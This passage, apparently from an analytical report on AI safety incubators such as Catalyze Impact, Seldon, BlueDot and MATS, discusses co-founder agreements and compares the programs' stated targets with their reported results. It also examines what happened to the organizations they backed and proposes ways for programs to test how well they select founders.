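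Dividing up the work doesn't settle who decides what the organization is for. A pair should agree on who makes the final decision in each area, such as research direction, hiring, money and public statements. The researcher might decide the research agenda, and the generalist might decide whom to hire for operations. The founders should make some decisions together, including whether to change the product or take money from an AI company, and for those they need a way to break a tie. Mehta and Thibodeau each owned half of their company, so neither could outvote the other. They could have named an adviser whose decision both would accept, or agreed in advance that one of them would decide after hearing the other out. Nonprofits have a board for this, but a board made up of the two founders and a friend of one of them will rarely settle a dispute between them.

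Views on AI risk need the same treatment, because two people can both be very worried about AI and want quite different organizations. A founder who expects extremely capable systems within two years may want to spend the whole grant this year and skip hiring juniors, while a partner who expects them in 15 years may want to train people. They may also disagree about whether it's acceptable to do work that makes AI systems more useful as well as safer, which is the kind of harm that worried Cleo. Each could write down what work they would refuse, whose money they wouldn't take, and what would make them close the organization. They should do this separately before comparing answers, because people who want a partnership to work tend to agree with whatever they hear first.

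In its 2023 proposal, Catalyze planned to help founders protect their mission with a legal charter that would make it harder for an organization to drift from its original purpose, and to help them vet investors and board members. These measures were mostly a defense against outsiders, but the charter would also help in a dispute between founders, provided they had agreed on what it meant. In Mehta's experience at an accelerator, companies that wanted serious investment had to give up many of their safety goals, and most of the safety work that investors would fund was security software. Co-founders who haven't discussed how much they would compromise for funding will end up having that discussion when they are almost out of money.

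Co-founders least like to discuss how they would part. Closing down a company owned half and half took Mehta and Thibodeau time and care, even though both behaved well. Mehta's next split involved less administration, but she still had to deal with who owned the work and what was fair pay for it. Companies commonly use vesting, under which founders earn their shares over several years and usually get none if they leave in the first year. Without it, someone who leaves after six months can keep half of a company that the other person goes on to build. Vesting doesn't settle who may use the code or the name, so founders need a separate agreement on that.

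Co-founders of a nonprofit have no shares to divide when they part, but they still have to decide who keeps the grant, who looks after the staff, and who may continue the research agenda under another name. Funders may have backed one founder in particular, so the pair should ask them early what would happen if that person left. The temporary arrangement that CEA offered its second co-founder avoids much of this. The person was paid for the trial and knew when the pay would stop and what the longer commitment depended on, so either side could end the arrangement in July without having to dissolve anything.

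## What have the AI safety programs' choices produced so far?

In 2023, before choosing any founders, Catalyze wrote down what would count as success. No other incubator seems to have published targets in advance, so Catalyze's pilot allows the best comparison of a program's targets with its results.

The targets were set for a much larger program, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Catalyze Impact had budgeted $635,000 for 20 people, including stipends for all of them and two months of housing in London. It thought even a reduced version would need $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and announced an "adjusted version". The pilot spent one month in London and offered stipends only on request. Catalyze had warned that a cheaper program might not attract the senior people it expected to found the best organizations, so a missed target could be due to the small budget as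 easily as to bad choices.

| Target set in 2023 | Reported after the pilot |
|---|---|
| At least 8 suitable researchers and 8 suitable entrepreneurs take part | 16 founders listed; no breakdown or count of everyone who took part |
| At least 30% of the organizations raise over $1 million each within a year | First funding for three of the 11: nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 |
| At least three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the program four months later | Not reported |
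| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the program | Not reported, but 85% rated their time at least three times as valuable as the alternative |
| Participants meet 20 people, on average, whom they could ask for a favor | Not reported |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences | Not due until early 2027 |

The funding target was probably out of reach from the start. Thirty percent of 11 organizations means four, but when Catalyze Impact introduced the cohort, only TamperSec was looking for more than $1 million. Netholabs named no figure, and the other nine wanted between $50,000 and $700,000. Even if donors had given them all what they asked for, at most two would have passed $1 million. Either the target didn't suit young research nonprofits, or Catalyze had chosen founders with more modest plans than it had hoped for.

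Catalyze Impact's most quoted result is that its program sped up participants' progress by about 11 months on average. This figure relies on participants' own guesses about how long they would have taken without the program, which nobody can know. A few large guesses could also account for most of the average. If 2 of 16 founders said five years and the other 14 said four months, the average would be 11 months. Catalyze Impact later changed the wording, writing in an autumn 2025 job advertisement that the program had either enabled participants to found their organization or accelerated them by 11 months. It isn't clear how the average counts participants who would never have founded an organization without the program.

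Participants' ratings of their time have a similar problem. At the end of the online phase, 66 percent rated it at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and after London 85 percent did. But Catalyze let only some people go on to London, so selection alone could explain the rise. For example, if 16 of 24 online participants gave a high rating, and 11 of those 16 were among 13 who went to London, the share would rise from 67 to 85 percent without anyone changing their rating.

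### What became of the eleven organizations

Some of the organizations existed before Catalyze chose them. TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the program began, and had support from three other sources. Netholabs already had working equipment for recording mouse brain activity and was planning its third animal research facility. Catalyze first said the eleven organizations had "participated" in the program, but in a later advertisement it counted them all as "incubated".

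| Organization | Founders listed in early 2025 | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien | 1 | Gained a co-founder; became a company in early 2026; over by summer 2026 |
| Lyra Research | 1 | Became part of Coordinal Research in 2025; dormant since spring 2026 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed startup | 1 | Also became part of Coordinal; Thibodeau left in October 2025 |
| Wiser Human | 2 | 2025: had $15,000 in donations and had applied for larger grants |
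| AI Leadership Collective | 2 | 2025: pair still together, with seed funding for a communications project |
| TamperSec | 1 | Early 2025: had built two versions of its hardware and was hiring |
| Netholabs | 3 | Early 2025: seeking investors |
| More Light | 1 | Early 2025: protecting a person in conflict with a large AI company |
| Live Theory | 1 | Early 2025: seeking money to pay about four people |
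| Anchor Research | 1 | Early 2025: had built a first framework for testing AI agents over long periods |
| Aintelope | 2 | Early 2025: planning two or three papers that year |

The last six rows give each organization's position around the end of the program, so they don't show which organizations are still running. The AI Leadership Collective had intended to run a fellowship for employees of AI companies but seems to have changed its plans within months.

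Luthien's story is the best documented. Dhyani founded it alone, and Dhyani's public Manifund profile shows $170,470 in donations to Luthien, close to the sum Catalyze reported. *Luthien*, a page from CoMotion, the University of Washington's innovation center, names Scott Wofford, who wasn't on Catalyze's list, as co-founder. In early 2026, Luthien (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public-benefit corporation. It had joined Seldon's second batch, which accepted only for-profits, and it found grants too slow for a market where companies were quickly adopting coding agents.

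A few months later, Dhyani and Wofford had apparently split. The proposal from Dhyani's new group, Separatrix, *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, doesn't mention Wofford. According to the proposal, the group consisted of Dhyani and his long-term partner, a software engineer, and had about $30,000 left over from Luthien. Separatrix studies how to get AI systems to cooperate with people without deceiving them, and Dhyani credits Luthien with motivating much of the agenda. Separatrix has since received about $205,000 on Manifund, more than Luthien did there.

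Whether Catalyze chose well in this case depends on whether it was choosing an organization or a founder. The organization lasted about a year and a half, but the founder has learned something and persuaded donors to back him again. A program that decides which of these to count only after seeing the results can nearly always find a success.

It is also hard to say who deserves credit for Coordinal's first funding. Catalyze reported $110,000 from members of its own donor circle, while Mehta, who had founded Lyra, says the first investment was $125,000. Catalyze had arranged the first meeting with the funder, but in Mehta's account the funder turned down both his pitch and Thibodeau's during the program. In April 2025, a contact from a shared office reintroduced them, and Mehta spent three hours writing the email that changed the funder's mind. A year later, Coefficient Giving declined Mehta's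 request for $1 million because he had too little research experience.

Two of the three organizations that Catalyze presented as examples had stopped by the summer of 2026. Both founders had praised the program warmly, and Mehta couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without it. He may well be right, but a founder's gratitude is weak evidence that the organization will last.

### What the other programs count

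| Program | Its figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Incubator Week | 50 participants; over $10 million in outside funding | How many organizations, how many applicants, and which money counts |
| Seldon Labs, first batch | Over $10 million raised by its companies together | The amount for each company and the number it turned down |
| MATS | About 10% of alumni co-founded AI safety startups; 446 fellows so far | What counts as a startup and how many still exist |

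Staff at each program compiled these figures. BlueDot's total averages $200,000 per participant, but one success could account for most of it. If the 50 people formed 25 teams and one of them raised $6 million, the other 24 would have raised about $167,000 each. The total also covers only about a year, because BlueDot's first incubator was in autumn 2025. It measures how quickly participants raised money, possibly for projects they had started before joining.

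Seldon, unusually, has answered a question about its own contribution. On its fundraising page, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked what difference it had made to the companies in its first batch. Esben Kran, a co-founder, replied that it had brought them at least $565,000 of direct investment they wouldn't otherwise have received. That is less than 6 percent of the $10 million. He also credited Seldon with one company's successful funding round and with blocking an investor who might have ruined another company's mission, so the full contribution may be larger. But he conceded that it had changed the companies' strategies less than it might have, because the founders had strong and usually good opinions. If so, either Seldon contributed to their success mostly by choosing them, or they would have done well without it.

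MATS didn't select for founding before its new track opened in autumn 2026. Its founding rate of 10 percent, or roughly 45 people, therefore suggests how many founders come out of a program that selects researchers. An incubator that selects for founding should have a higher rate, and Catalyze surely did, since most people who apply to an incubator already want to found something. A fair comparison would have to consider what the founders achieved.

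Adding up the programs' figures would count some organizations more than once. MATS and Seldon both list Workshop Labs. Luthien's founder went through MATS, Catalyze and then Seldon, so all three could count him. When Kidd gave Catalyze some of its first money, he disclosed that many of its participants would probably be MATS alumni, and that funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieve.

Halcyon Futures has no cohort to report on, and calculating a success rate would require complete lists of the people it has backed and those it turned down.

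### Why these figures can't show good selection

The figures all leave out rejected applicants. Over 200 people applied to Catalyze's pilot, and only 16 are on its list of founders. If some of the others went on to start organizations that are still running, the pilot's record would look different.

A common objection to incubators is that great founders succeed without help. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd answers that Y Combinator has produced some great startups, and that support can help founders who lack access to the places where grantmakers spend their time. This is a reasonable defense of helping founders, but a program's good results still don't show that it caused its founders' success. A program that picked only people who would have succeeded anyway would also have excellent results, and its participants might still say it had saved them months.

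Satisfaction ratings don't help much either. Participants in a recent MATS program gave it 9.4 out of 10 on average, but people can enjoy a program and learn a lot from it without being the right people to admit. Arkose, a nonprofit that spoke one-to-one with experienced machine-learning professionals about AI safety, reported that 78 percent of 311 people said their first call had accelerated their involvement. It closed because it couldn't raise enough money. Funders may have had good reasons to discount the ratings, but they explained too little in public for other field-builders to learn from the decision.

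Money raised is a better sign, because donors and investors have something to lose. But money from a program's own donors isn't an independent check, and all three sums that Catalyze reported came from its own donors. BlueDot leaves its own grants out of its total, but even a fully independent grant shows only that someone expects the work to be useful.

Small grants can also keep an organization going without giving it a fair test. Coordinal had to spend more than half of its $125,000 on computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Mehta suspects that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because the founders keep trying without having enough to succeed. If he is right, some early closures are due more to the size of the grant than to the founder.

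### Success without a market

If the commenter who described reluctant founders is right that funders, the big AI companies and Bay Area opinion take the place of customers, the measures of success will make a program that shares these groups' views appear to have chosen well, even when the views are wrong.

Coordinal shows how this could happen. Suppose Catalyze noticed that Coefficient Giving had turned Mehta down for lack of research experience, and gave research experience more weight in its next round. Its graduates would then raise more money, and staff would conclude that their selection had improved, even if the graduates' organizations did no more to make people safer.

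Kidd replied that MATS has some mentors with unusual views and requires people to declare conflicts of interest, including those with colleagues, partners and frequent collaborators. He expects the field to concentrate less on a few agendas as it grows and becomes more varied. MATS's rules probably make decisions fairer, but they don't provide an outcome that anyone could later check the decisions against.

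Another possible reply is that customers wouldn't judge these organizations better than grantmakers do. Few people pay much for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, and a grantmaker who has spent years on AI risk knows more about it than most buyers. This is a good argument for having expert funders, but a weaker one for treating their grants as proof of success, because the experts disagree and seldom find out who was right.

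Seldon's companies have customers, including Anthropic and xAI, which shows that somebody found their products useful enough to pay for. But these customers build the systems that the safety work is supposed to make safer, and they may prefer products that make their models easier to sell. Seldon says one likely way for its second batch to fail is that companies drift away from safety-critical problems. In that case, it expects to end up with competent teams building related tools. Those teams could still raise millions and sign contracts, so the figures Seldon reports would look much the same.

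Even useful work may make no difference if someone else would have done it anyway. In early 2026, Mehta spent about $30,000 running his research agents on RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on research engineering. Their average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62 within a month. Newer models soon matched or beat that score without his system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, came to include much of what he had built earlier. He thinks the work might have helped him raise money if he had done it six to ten months sooner. He also thinks funding steers nonprofits toward ideas everyone already accepts and companies toward products, so the field produces too little that wouldn't happen otherwise. Funders turned him down, which gives him a reason to believe this, but his own tools are a good example of the problem.

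### How a program could test its choices

The easiest test would be to compare founders' results with their own plans. In early 2025, most of the eleven set public goals that an outsider could check. TamperSec wanted a product ready for sale that year, and the AI Leadership Collective planned to have 25 fellows in a pilot within six months. Lyra expected to have hundreds of AI agents working on harder safety problems within three months. A year later, Mehta's app still wasn't ready to share. A founder who misses a goal may have had a good reason to change direction, and one who sets easy goals will look reliable. Still, a record of goals and results for every participant would be more informative than the total amount raised.

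A program should also write down its predictions. Before discussing an applicant, each interviewer could privately estimate the chance that the person will be leading a useful organization in two years. Otherwise, staff will tend to remember having foreseen both their successes and their failures. If BlueDot's staff had written down which pairs they ruled out on the first day of their first incubator, we would know whether they were wrong about Exona's founders.

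Keeping rejected applicants' scores would allow a cleaner test of whether the scores predict success, because the program's help could not have affected these people's results. Suppose an incubator receives 200 applications a round, admits 16 and follows the other 184 for two years. If nine of them build something useful on their own, and the scores have a validity of 0.3 across all 184, one round gives about an even chance of detecting the link by the usual statistical standards. Two rounds raise the chance to about three in four.

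Tracking the applicants who narrowly missed admission would show whether the program's choices and help together make a difference. For example, 6 of the 16 people admitted might run a useful organization two years later, compared with 2 of the 16 who came closest to getting in. A gap that large would arise by luck more than one time in five, so a single round proves little. If a second round had the same result, the gap across both rounds would arise by luck about one time in 25. Separating the effect of the program's choices from the effect of its help would take more people, or a lottery among borderline applicants.

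Both tests depend on someone deciding what "useful" means, and that shouldn't be program staff. It would be better for several experts who disagree about AI safety to assess each organization's work without knowing which program its founder attended, or whether any program accepted them. They could ask who has used the work, what it changed, and whether somebody else would soon have done the same. For founder pairs, the program would record whether they were still together at fixed intervals, such as after 6, 12 and 24 months. It would include everyone who started the program, even those who left in the first week.

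Catalyze has come closest to planning such a system. Its autumn 2025 job advertisement said that the new program lead would measure participants' satisfaction, the money they raised and their organizations' impact, and that the talent lead would track how well selection was working. The advertisement doesn't mention following rejected applicants, who would be the hardest to track. Many won't answer a program's emails, and those who do may be the ones with good news. Programs could ask on the application form for permission to follow up, and rely partly on public records. Dhyani's Manifund profile, for example, lists each donation to both of his projects. A shared list of applicants would also show which founders had been through several programs, so that the programs didn't all count them as their own.
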